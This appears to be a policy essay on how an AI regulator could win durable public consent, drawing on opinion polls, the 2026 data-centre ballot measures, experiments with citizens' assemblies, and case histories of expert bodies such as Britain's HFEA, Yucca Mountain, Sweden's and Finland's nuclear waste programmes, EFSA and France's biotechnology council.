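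More people worry about AI's threat to workers and its misuse by humans than about AI escaping human control. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters thought AI threatened American workers, while 62% feared it could escape human control and endanger humanity. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. People still take loss of control seriously, and in the Associated Press poll they were about as keen for the government to prevent it as to protect workers. But an agency that studied only loss of control would neglect what many people consider the more likely harm.

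Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. Both groups preferred safety to innovation and government to private authority, but this elite group's preference for safety was weaker and its preference for government was stronger. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution. An expert agency would recruit mostly from this group, so its staff might be more willing than the public to accept risks for the sake of innovation, and more confident that officials should make the choice.

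### The votes on data centres

Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so it helps to compare their opinions with what they do. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere, and that its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

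Polls had predicted the direction of these votes, but not the size of the defeat. In October, 56% of voters supported limits on building data centres, with support at 69% among Democrats but only 43% among Republicans. Earlier in the year, only 21% of respondents to the Annenberg survey favoured data centres, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. The results were probably more lopsided than the national polls partly because places usually vote only after enough residents have become angry.

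Local concerns decided the votes. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. People could read their electricity bills without an expert's help, and they could vote no without believing that AI might destroy humanity. Some of them presumably use chatbots that run in data centres elsewhere. The votes therefore don't show support for slowing AI down or for an agency that tests models.

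They do show that people will act against AI when they have a direct say and AI would burden them personally. But when an agency withdraws a popular model, the restriction burdens them instead, so the same people might vote against the agency.

### Consent that no survey has tested

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching citizens' preferences are more likely to last, so governments that want durable support should put safety first and strengthen public oversight. This is plausible, and they support it with earlier research on compliance and trust. But their experiment can't test it, because respondents chose once between hypothetical proposals and never lived with the consequences, such as losing a tool they used at work or learning a year later that the regulator had blocked a harmless model. They also answered before the alarms of September 2026, when opinion was still changing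 quickly. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 36% a year earlier.

Researchers could make the choices more realistic. They could tell respondents that an agency had withdrawn the AI model they used most, give half of them evidence a week later that the danger had been exaggerated, and ask both groups whether the agency should keep its powers. Respondents would still know that they weren't really losing the model, but their answers would come closer to measuring durable consent.

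Americans' confidence in government regulation of AI shifted along party lines after the presidency changed hands. The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026, under Donald Trump, how confident they were that the US government would regulate AI effectively. The share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans (Pew Research Center, 2026). The national figure rose only from 62% to 67%, so it doesn't show most of the change within each party.

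Democrats may have been reacting to the new administration's actions as well as to who was in charge, since Trump opposed slowing AI down. But confidence that AI companies would act responsibly also became more partisan, even though the election didn't change who ran the companies. In 2024, about 60% of each party's supporters had little or no confidence in them. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did.

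Pew asked about the government as a whole, so support for an agency with its own reputation might be more stable. Pollsters in Britain could test this by asking about the AI Security Institute by name before and after the next change of government, though this would work only if people had heard of it.

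## Does public deliberation win consent beyond those who take part?

Unlike most people who answer a poll about AI oversight, members of a mini-public have to study the subject. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites research in which members made better-informed judgements and came to trust politics more. But in a country of 50 million people, an assembly of 100 includes only one person in every 500,000.

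An AI regulator could hope for two separate effects from an assembly. Members might change their minds about a risk, and the wider public might accept a decision more readily because an assembly had considered it. The first can happen without the second, since members may come to support a policy after six weekends of evidence while people who did not take part still oppose it.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

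In 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation?, a debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) called it Europe's most wide-ranging debate on the subject to date. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government had promised to consider the views of lay people as well as its expert advisers. Separate teams reviewed the science and the economics, and an independent board with members from all sides of the dispute oversaw the debate.

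The board wanted the public to frame the questions. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people to learn how participants would approach the subject. Eight of the workshops were for people not already involved in the dispute. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anyone could attend the meetings, which included six professionally run national events and more than 600 local ones. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that an estimated 20,000 people came and that the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires.

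The people who completed the questionnaires overwhelmingly opposed GM crops. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54% never wanted to see them grown in Britain, while 2% would accept them in any circumstances. Because these people had chosen to take part, the debate's official evaluators commissioned interviews with a representative sample of 1,363 people as soon as it was over. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of that sample opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither.

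Self-selection can easily produce a gap of this size. If opponents make up 36% of the population and are ten times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire, they will return about 85% of them. Collecting another 36,000 questionnaires in the same way wouldn't reduce this bias. Coghlan (2003) reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers at the meetings counted five opponents for every supporter or neutral person, and that groups opposed to GM crops had urged their members to attend.

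The open debate exaggerated opposition more than it exaggerated worry. In the representative sample, 85% thought that scientists and others did not know enough about the long-term health effects of GM food, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation consortium, told FoodNavigator that the survey broadly matched the debate's findings on both points (*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004). *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) described public opinion as fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

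### What happened in the closed groups

The organisers knew that open meetings would attract campaigners, so they also recruited a broad cross-section of 77 people into ten closed groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject using official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned.

The members began with less fixed opinions than the people at the open meetings. After two weeks they were more willing to accept that GM technology might bring medical benefits or help poor countries, but they were also more worried about its risks. Above all, they became more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health. They mostly wanted delay, further tests and firm regulation, while just over half of the active participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops at all.

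The board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged with the subject. This is weak evidence about deliberation, because the members filled in the second questionnaire at the start of their second meeting, after only one discussion and two weeks of private reading, some of it from interested parties. The researchers also didn't compare the members with similar people who hadn't taken part, who might also have changed their minds that summer. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes a letter to *Nature* in which Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed the board's use of these groups as a control for the open debate.

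National polls do not show that opinion was also hardening in the rest of the country. Opposition to GM food was 56% in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% in the evaluators' survey that summer, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 39%. The evaluators' survey asked many more questions about risk than the earlier polls did, which may have affected the answers. Even so, the conclusions 77 people reached after two weeks of reading were a poor guide to the direction of public opinion.

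### The late evidence and the decision

The public had to discuss GM crops before seeing most of the official evidence. The science panel reported in July, the month the debate ended. Results from the farm-scale wildlife trials came out in October, after the board had published its report.

*Conduct of the GM public debate* (Curry, 2003) reports that in November 2003 a House of Commons committee called the debate innovative but "an opportunity missed", because the evidence came too late and few people took part who did not already have views on GM crops. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting far too tight a deadline. The organisers had already secured double the original budget and more time. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told The Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".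 He had left office by the time the government made its decision, so he had less reason than his former colleagues to defend it.

On 9 March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials. It would accept the GM maize until October 2006, provided that farmers managed it as in the trials and the companies monitored changes in herbicide use. The trial results alone could explain this decision. According to the UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), the GM beet and spring rape had been worse for many groups of wildlife than conventional varieties, and the GM maize had been better.

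In the exchange in Hansard (2004), the Conservative John Whittingdale said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops, and asked what the point of the debate had been. He was treating the people who returned questionnaires as the public, a mistake the evaluators had corrected in print a month earlier. Beckett answered that the advisory commission that proposed the debate had not meant it as a referendum.

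She was right about that, but a promise to consider people's views is too vague for anyone to show whether the government has kept it. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on policy, as some participants had suspected it would. Three weeks after Beckett's announcement, Bayer CropScience abandoned the maize, saying that government constraints had made it uneconomic (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)). The delay that the closed groups had wanted came from a company's commercial decision.

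The evaluators' survey came before the decision, so it can't show whether the debate made other people more willing to accept that decision. It did find that 81% of respondents thought the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, while only 45% wanted to be consulted personally. This is encouraging for citizens' assemblies because many people seem to want the public involved without needing to take part themselves.

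### How people judge a decision they lose

Germann and colleagues tested how assemblies affect people who don't take part in them, in a study in Ireland between December 2020 and January 2021. They asked 1,309 adults whether the state should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes and replacing most other benefits. Each person then read a fictional account of how Ireland had decided the question. The decision always went against that person's stated preference, because people who get what they want will usually accept a decision however the authorities reach it.

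In a third of the accounts there was no citizens' assembly. In another third, an assembly recommended what the country then decided, and in the rest it recommended the opposite. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. The participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, both from 0 to 10. The regression results of Germann and colleagues imply these average ratings:

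| How Ireland decided | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament followed the assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament overruled the assembly | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum, no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum agreed with the assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum went against the assembly | 6.9 | 7.0 |

A citizens' assembly made people more willing to accept a decision they had opposed, provided parliament followed the assembly's advice. When parliament overruled the assembly, acceptance was hardly higher than with no assembly. A referendum raised acceptance even more than an assembly did, presumably because everyone can vote in it, whereas an assembly includes only a few people chosen by lot. Most of the improvement came from people who distrusted politicians, whom another committee of officials would be least likely to reassure.

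The difference in ratings mixes the effect of a parliament following an assembly's advice with the effect of people hearing what the assembly recommended, which matters for anyone planning an assembly on AI. Because everyone in the experiment got a decision they opposed, those whose parliament followed the assembly also learned that the assembly disagreed with them. They may have accepted the decision more readily because ordinary people had studied the question and reached the opposite view. Those whose parliament overruled the assembly learned that well-informed citizens agreed with them.

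Ireland was also a favourable place for the test because about two thirds of its voters had heard of the 2016–2018 national assembly. In most countries, researchers would have to explain what an assembly is before people could form an opinion of one.

### When the government ignores the advice

An online experiment in Flanders, Belgium, separated the two effects better. In June and July 2020, 3,102 people read mock newspaper articles about how the Flemish government had decided to spend an extra €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 citizens chosen by lot had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided without an assembly. A computer picked the measures at random from a list of eight, so readers were equally likely to agree with the assembly whether or not the government adopted its recommendations.

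The participants then said how much they trusted the government, how fair the process was and whether they would accept the result. Compared with decisions made without an assembly, their support tended to be higher when the government adopted both recommendations and lower when it adopted neither. The second result is a *backfire*, in which a measure meant to raise acceptance lowers it. The sample came from a volunteer panel that overrepresented older people, men and the highly educated, so the size of the effect may differ in the whole population.

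The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found something similar in an earlier, small-scale experiment. One person divided $20, keeping $17 and leaving the participant $3. Participants who had spoken to that person before the division thought the person less fair and were less satisfied than those who couldn't speak, although everyone received the same amount. People may take an invitation to speak as a sign that somebody will listen, and resent it more when nobody does.

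The Irish participants reacted less badly when a parliament overruled an assembly. Some may have taken comfort from the assembly's support, and many had seen Irish governments accept some recommendations and drop others. In both experiments, a government gained little from an assembly it ignored, but the results differ on whether holding one did harm. A minister who already knows what to do about an AI model should probably not ask an assembly first.

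### Who sits in the assembly

Outsiders can't question the members of an assembly or vote them out, but they can judge whether the members resemble them. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, in *How minipublics can help democracy*, argue that people are more supportive of a mini-public and its results when they see its members as "people like them". The effect may partly run the other way, since it is easier to identify with people who agree with you. Still, the argument offers an answer to Lafont's objection that outsiders have no better reason to defer to an assembly than to experts, because people may defer to someone who started from a position like their own.

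Public deliberation may win less consent from outsiders when the participants are unrepresentative. In an experiment with 1,308 people, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that small biases in membership reduced the gain in perceived legitimacy and larger ones could erase it. This is a serious problem for AI, because a panel can meet its quotas for age and education even if half its members are software developers.

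Outsiders may not look closely at how a citizens' jury was run unless somebody points out a bias. Researchers in Finland showed 2,992 people information about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. Reading the jury's recommendations and its reasons for them raised trust in the jury, while details of its organiser, its members and their competence made no difference to general trust. An AI regulator might therefore gain more by publishing a jury's reasoning in plain language than by advertising how the jury was selected. It would still need a sound selection method, because opponents would soon find and publicise any flaws.

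People can like the idea of a mini-public and still be wary of a real one that they have barely heard of. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil studied citizens' panels that had examined ballot questions in three American states. On average, respondents were unsure about these panels or inclined to distrust them. Belgians were more hopeful about mini-publics in general. Most of the 1,579 people surveyed by Van Dijk et al. (2023) expected them to solve problems more than create them, and discontented citizens were especially hopeful.

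They may also want an assembly to have limited powers. Students who were asked to choose between designs for such forums preferred ones with little authority and a highly representative membership. This preference creates a difficulty, because the Flemish experiment suggests that the same public may resent a government that treats an assembly's advice as optional.

### Ireland and France

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion is the usual example of success. From late 2016, 99 people chosen to mirror the population spent five weekends on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 64% of them voted to recommend that abortion be available without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee then examined their report and proposed a twelve-week limit, and the government published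 an outline of the law it would pass if voters repealed the ban. In May 2018, 66% voted to repeal it.

The two percentages don't prove that the assembly spoke for the country, because voters were deciding whether to repeal the ban, while the assembly's 64% supported a particular and very liberal replacement. The assembly probably helped politicians raise a subject they had avoided for decades. But the voters also had a long public campaign and a vote of their own, so nobody can say how much of their acceptance came from the assembly. In the experiment by Germann and colleagues, a referendum alone increased acceptance more than an assembly alone.

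A citizens' assembly's proposal can also fail in a referendum even when most voters support it. In 2005, voters in the Canadian province of British Columbia considered a new electoral system designed by an assembly. Almost 58% supported it, but the government had set a legal threshold of 60% beforehand, so the province kept the old system.

In 2019 President Macron promised that the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. The 150 members, chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators then reworked many others. By the count that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact. The count gives a minor measure the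 same weight as a constitutional amendment, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the programme survived. But when the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

A government should not promise to enact whatever 150 people propose before knowing what it is, but if it promises too little, participants may suspect it has already decided, as they did in Britain. The Irish parliament promised that the government would respond to every recommendation and, if it accepted one that needed a referendum, say when it would hold the vote. People could check whether the government did this. Some proposals, including one for fixed parliamentary terms, led to no change, but the government had never promised to adopt them all.

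### Public deliberation on AI

In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online programme for public discussion, to every resident who wanted to say how companies and officials should build, use and govern AI. GM Nation? had been similarly open. The California programme had begun as a pilot after the Los Angeles fires, when thousands of local people helped to produce 19 recommendations for the recovery. The state published participants' priorities for AI on 13 October.

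According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants gave the most support to holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

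Anyone could join, so the report is better evidence of what engaged Californians care about than of how many Californians agree with them. The British experience suggests that the report's list of concerns is more reliable than the strength of feeling behind it. At least one concern was widespread, since American voters turned against data centres in local ballots three weeks later.

Newsom's office says the recommendations will help guide policy. That will be hard to check, because California had already passed a frontier AI transparency law before the exercise opened, and a governor who favours such rules can cite the report to support whatever policy comes next. A clearer test would be whether Newsom adopts a recommendation he dislikes, or at least publishes his reasons for rejecting one.

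In March 2024, Taiwan held a narrower discussion on how to use AI to keep online information trustworthy, at a time when fraudsters were filling social media with fake celebrity endorsements. Its digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of those who volunteered. They met online in small groups, with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. That July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements.

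This is much closer to a visible result than California has come so far, although the public was already angry about the fraud and the government had strong reasons to act. A ban on fake endorsements hurts almost no one except the fraudsters and the platforms that sell them advertising. The exercise therefore provides little evidence on whether an assembly could help people accept losing an AI model they used every day.

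### What a regulator could rely on

The best-supported condition for winning over outsiders is that the government acts on the assembly's recommendations. The Irish and Flemish experiments both support this despite their different designs, and the bad feeling after the French convention is consistent with their results. But both experiments used hypothetical decisions, and participants gave their opinions within minutes. The evidence that balanced membership matters is weaker, and it's unclear how much outsiders would notice it.

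Referendums had the largest effect in the Irish experiment. A country could hardly hold one on every AI model, but it could hold a single vote on whether a public body may block models. Voters would then have consented to the power before seeing how it would be used in any particular case.

An AI regulator can't honestly promise to follow an assembly's advice if new test results might contradict it. It could promise to answer every recommendation publicly, as the Irish government did, and could add a deadline. This would be the easiest promise to keep, but neither experiment tested whether people outside the assembly respond better to a reasoned refusal than to no answer.

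## Expert bodies that kept public consent and bodies that lost it

Some expert bodies have had decades to make unpopular decisions, commit errors and outlive the governments that created them, so their records can show whether public consent lasts, which experiments on citizens' assemblies can't. Britain's embryo regulator and the nuclear waste programmes of Sweden and Finland have held up fairly well, while America's plan to bury waste at Yucca Mountain and France's advisory council on biotechnology did not. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) survived, but disputes about its independence led to new rules.

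### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into IVF and embryo research. Its members came from "a wide range of professions and interests", according to Hansard (1984). No country had yet legislated on the subject. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin used declassified files to reconstruct the committee's meeting of 9 November 1983 on embryo experiments. The members began with a tally of the letters received: eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos.

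The letters were poor evidence of public opinion, because people who write to an inquiry are rarely typical and anti-abortion groups were campaigning hard. Still, the committee could not claim that the public already agreed with it.

The committee had agreed early on not to decide when life begins, which it considered "a matter of belief as much as science", and asked instead how much protection an embryo should have. A briefing paper suggested possible limits at five or six days, when implantation in the womb begins, at eleven or twelve days, when it ends, and at 14 days. It described these limits as somewhat arbitrary and noted that new technology could undermine the reasons for them. The committee chose 14 days, shortly before the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis, usually appears. Seven of the 16 members dissented. Three opposed any embryo research, and four opposed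 creating embryos for research. The committee printed their objections in its report.

Parliament took six years to act on the Warnock report. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* records Warnock's view that the delay gave people time to get used to the idea. In an interview excerpted by BioEdge, she called the 14-day limit "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". She was judging her own work, and scientists had also campaigned for research during those years, so the limit may deserve less credit than she gave it.

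The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects clinics and research projects. Parliament kept control of the limit, and breaking it is a crime. Neither doctors nor embryo researchers may chair the authority, and at least half its members must come from outside those groups. Staff with a conscientious objection can refuse to take part. Franklin attributes the law's durability to a bargain in which scientists may do controversial research if they accept very strict supervision.

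The HFEA has since met two of the tests of durable consent. In 2002 a white couple treated in Leeds had mixed-race twins because the clinic had used the wrong man's sperm. An official inquiry criticised the HFEA's inspections as well as the hospital, but the authority kept its powers and tightened its rules. The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to abolish the HFEA and transfer its work, and that of the Human Tissue Authority, to larger regulators. The Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013) reports that 75% of the 109 respondents disagreed with the proposal and 8% agreed. The government dropped the plan.

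Most of the respondents were organisations, so this shows consent among people who dealt with the HFEA more than among the public. The British Fertility Society, which represents people who work in fertility treatment, thought IVF no longer needed a specialist regulator, while the Church of England wanted to keep the two authorities. If the clinics had captured the HFEA, one would expect the Society to defend it and the Church to criticise it, though clinics can also dislike a regulator simply for its paperwork.

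In 2023 another government review, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)*, decided to keep the HFEA. It warned that a merger would save little and could reduce public confidence. The reviewers consulted clinics, patients and officials but did not hold a public consultation. They also supported replacing most of the HFEA's government grant with higher fees from clinics, so the businesses it inspects would pay for nearly all of its work.

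### The vote on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause incurable disease. Doctors can help a mother avoid passing them on by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into another woman's egg, but the resulting embryo has DNA from three people. The HFEA could not allow this treatment without Parliament's approval.

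The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority held a public consultation on mitochondrial replacement in 2012. *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013) describes how it worked. About 30 people attended workshops in each of three cities, and 92 came to open meetings. The organisers also surveyed a representative sample of 979 people, talked to seven people affected by mitochondrial disease and received 1,836 replies to an open questionnaire. This design allowed them to compare volunteers with the wider public, a comparison that the organisers of GM Nation? had left to their evaluators. Watermeyer and Rowe, whom the project's sponsors had commissioned, called the consultation a success, but some participants in Cardiff doubted that their views would influence policy.

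In February 2015 MPs approved mitochondrial donation by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords approved it by 280 to 48. Critics still objected to the quality of the debate. Haimes and Taylor, in *Sharpening the cutting edge*, thought even the name "mitochondrial donation" was wrong, because doctors transfer nuclear DNA and the other woman provides a whole egg. The appealing name may well have helped the campaign. *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* answers the charge of haste by citing nearly 18 years of discussion. Both papers could be right, since a long discussion can still use a misleading name.

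Eight babies have since been born through the treatment. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that most of the children have some cells with mutated mitochondrial DNA, but the great majority of their mitochondria work. The expert also thought older methods would suit most women at risk. This is a good result for a few families, but the public's reaction to a serious failure is still untested.

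For most of its history, the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Now, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, researchers have to destroy embryos that they might be able to study for longer. In 2024, the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, 2024). The HFEA's board papers and a recording of its discussion are online, according to Thompson in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*.

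Opponents already accuse the HFEA of ignoring the public. Right To Life UK's *Plans to remove 14-day limit for experimenting on embryos rejected by 97%* reports that 97% of members of the public who answered a consultation opposed changes that could lead to removing the 14-day limit. The group was campaigning against those changes and the respondents were self-selected, so the figure has the same weakness as the GM Nation? questionnaires. But a regulator that argues for a looser limit, even openly, gives people a reason to doubt its impartiality.

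The HFEA can't change the limit itself, which protects it somewhat. It asked for wider reform of the law in 2023, but the government had not formally responded when PoliticsHome reported on the subject. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has held a Citizens' Summit of more than 100 people. Its *Public dialogue*, available online, presents three approaches to the rule's future through fictional conversations, such as one between a Christian father and his daughter.

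### Yucca Mountain

A 1982 US law required the federal government to compare possible burial sites for nuclear waste in several states. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. In 1992 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to write a radiation standard specifically for that site. Even if the standard was sound, Nevadans could suspect that the government had written it to fit a decision already made.

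The state had a formal right to object, which its governor used in 2002, but Congress overrode him by majority votes in both houses. In 2004 a federal court threw out the standard because it covered only the first 10,000 years, although the National Academy of Sciences had advised that the peak danger might come later. In 2005 the government disclosed emails in which scientists working on the project appeared to discuss falsifying records.

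President Obama's administration then opposed the Yucca Mountain project and cut all its funding from the 2011 budget. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. turns to Sweden as model in nuclear waste storage* mentions the fierce resistance of Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who led the Senate majority. It was partly luck that a Nevadan held that post, and without him the government might well have built the repository. Yucca Mountain therefore shows how long imposed decisions stay vulnerable, since their opponents can still vote and may later control the budget, but it doesn't prove that such decisions always fail.

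### Sweden and Finland

Protests at several sites stopped early studies by SKB, the nuclear waste company owned by Sweden's reactor owners. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) describes how SKB sought volunteer municipalities between 1992 and 1995 and wrote to every municipality in the country. Two in the north allowed feasibility studies, then voted no in referendums. SKB left both and concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities.

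In 2009 SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn for its spent nuclear fuel repository after detailed studies of both. Östhammar Municipality could veto the repository, and Swedish law let the government override a veto only in narrow circumstances, such as when the country badly needed the facility and had no better site. A national authority capped the annual risk of harm at about one in a million for people in the most exposed group.

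Some researchers in Stockholm then challenged SKB's plan to seal the fuel in copper canisters about 500 metres underground, arguing that copper might corrode faster than the company expected. In January 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB resolved these doubts, while the radiation safety authority advised approval on the same day. Swedes could read both opinions, and SKB had to submit more evidence.

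Östhammar's council approved SKB's repository for spent nuclear fuel on 13 October 2020, by 38 votes to 7 with three abstentions (Dalton, 2020, *Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead*). The vote didn't end the dispute. According to MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020), some councillors asked why they weren't waiting for the review of a long-running corrosion experiment. MKG is an environmental group that opposed SKB's plan, and Sweden's nuclear waste fund paid for its work for years. The government approved the repository in 2022.

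In Finland, Posiva, a company owned by nuclear power producers, investigated four sites for a nuclear waste repository and found all of them safe enough, so it could choose partly by local acceptance. Eurajoki, which already had a nuclear power station, competed for the repository, though its council could have refused it. *The second repository for disposal* (2014) describes the government's decision in 2000 and Parliament's in 2001 as the turning point. Parliament later approved two increases in capacity.

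Local acceptance was not unanimous. *Community divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010) reports on a survey sent to 3,000 residents of Eurajoki and neighbouring municipalities in 2008. Some respondents did not trust the main sources of information about the project, but only a fifth of those surveyed replied, so the results give little indication of how common this distrust was.

### The European Food Safety Authority

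EFSA's founders separated its scientists from the politicians who approve products, but critics thought the scientists were still too close to industry. Diána Bánáti, who chaired EFSA's management board, also sat on the board of ILSI Europe, a research body funded largely by food and chemical companies. She gave up that seat in 2010 after complaints, then left EFSA in 2012 to run ILSI Europe. The European Ombudsman had already criticised EFSA for not properly examining the case of its GMO unit head, who left for Syngenta, a biotechnology company. In 2012 the EU's Court of Auditors found that none of the four agencies it examined, including EFSA, managed conflicts of interest adequately.

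EFSA tightened its rules. Using a broader definition than EFSA's, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found financial conflicts among 59% of EFSA's experts in 2013 and 46% in 2017. EFSA could reply that many of the people who know a product best have worked with the industry, and that excluding all of them would weaken its panels. But outsiders can check a list of interests much more easily than a toxicologist's judgement, so they will tend to judge the panel by the list.

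A larger dispute concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller that many GM crops tolerate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic", while EFSA considered it unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA had relied partly on company studies that the public could not read. More than a million people signed a petition to ban glyphosate and change how the EU assesses pesticides.

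The EU responded with a transparency law, which took effect in March 2021. Companies must register their studies when they commission them, and EFSA publishes the studies it receives, except for confidential details. Suppose a company commissions three studies of a new crop and one finds signs of harm. Before the law, the company could have submitted the other two without mentioning the third. Now the register should show that a study is missing, and EFSA can ask why.

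Publishing studies is a good answer to the suspicion that companies hide evidence, but EU governments still failed to agree on glyphosate in 2023, and the Commission renewed the herbicide's approval alone. Transparency also does not address other complaints. *Essential Features of Responsible Governance of Agricultural Biotechnology* (Hartley, Gillund and colleagues, 2016) argued that risk assessors make value choices while calling their work "science-based". It also objected that the public could comment only at the end, on assessments that experts had already defined. Publishing more studies gives critics better material for those comments, but it does not let them change what EFSA assesses.

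### France's High Council for Biotechnology

France tried to correct this fault with a 2008 law that created the High Council for Biotechnology. The council had a scientific committee to assess risks and a second committee, which included farmers, companies, trade unions and environmental groups, to consider economic, ethical and social questions. Both advised ministers, who made the decisions.

The council came close to what advocates of deliberative risk governance recommend, yet it broke down over a paper on new plant-breeding techniques. In 2016 Yves Bertheau resigned from the scientific committee, complaining that it had refused to publish his dissent from the paper. Seven environmental and farming organisations then withdrew from the social committee. The government abolished the council at the start of 2022 and divided its work among the food safety agency, the national ethics committee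 and an advisory assembly of social and economic groups.

The council's critics had seats but no power to stop anything, so leaving was their strongest protest. A fairer procedure for dissent might have kept them longer. The Warnock committee faced a comparable split and printed the minority's reasons. But its members only had to produce one report, whereas the French committees were supposed to keep working through a dispute that had already lasted more than a decade. The council's failure is also mostly evidence about organised groups, because few French people are likely to have followed its work closely enough to give or withdraw their consent.

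### Comparing the arrangements

| Case | Who set the acceptable risk | Who paid | Who could refuse | How dissent appeared | After a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British embryo research | Parliament, on the Warnock committee's advice | Clinics, with a government grant | Parliament; individual staff on grounds of conscience | In the committee's report | The HFEA survived a clinic scandal and a plan to abolish it |
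| Yucca Mountain | A federal agency, after Congress had picked the site | Mainly a fee on nuclear electricity | Nevada, but Congress could override it | Nevada's own studies and a federal review board | A new administration cut the funding |
| Sweden | The radiation safety authority | Reactor owners | The host council, with a narrow exception | A court's opinion and critics' reports | SKB supplied more evidence and the plan went ahead |
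| Finland | The government and its radiation authority | Reactor owners | The host council and Parliament | Statements during the approval process | No comparable shock before approval |
| EFSA | EU law in general terms, EFSA's panels in detail | The EU, though companies pay for their own studies | Governments, but only for cultivation and only since 2015 | Minority opinions in its reports | New rules on conflicts and transparency |
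| French council | Ministers | The French state | Ministers; members could only resign | Alongside official advice, but Bertheau said the council omitted his | Critics left and the government abolished it |

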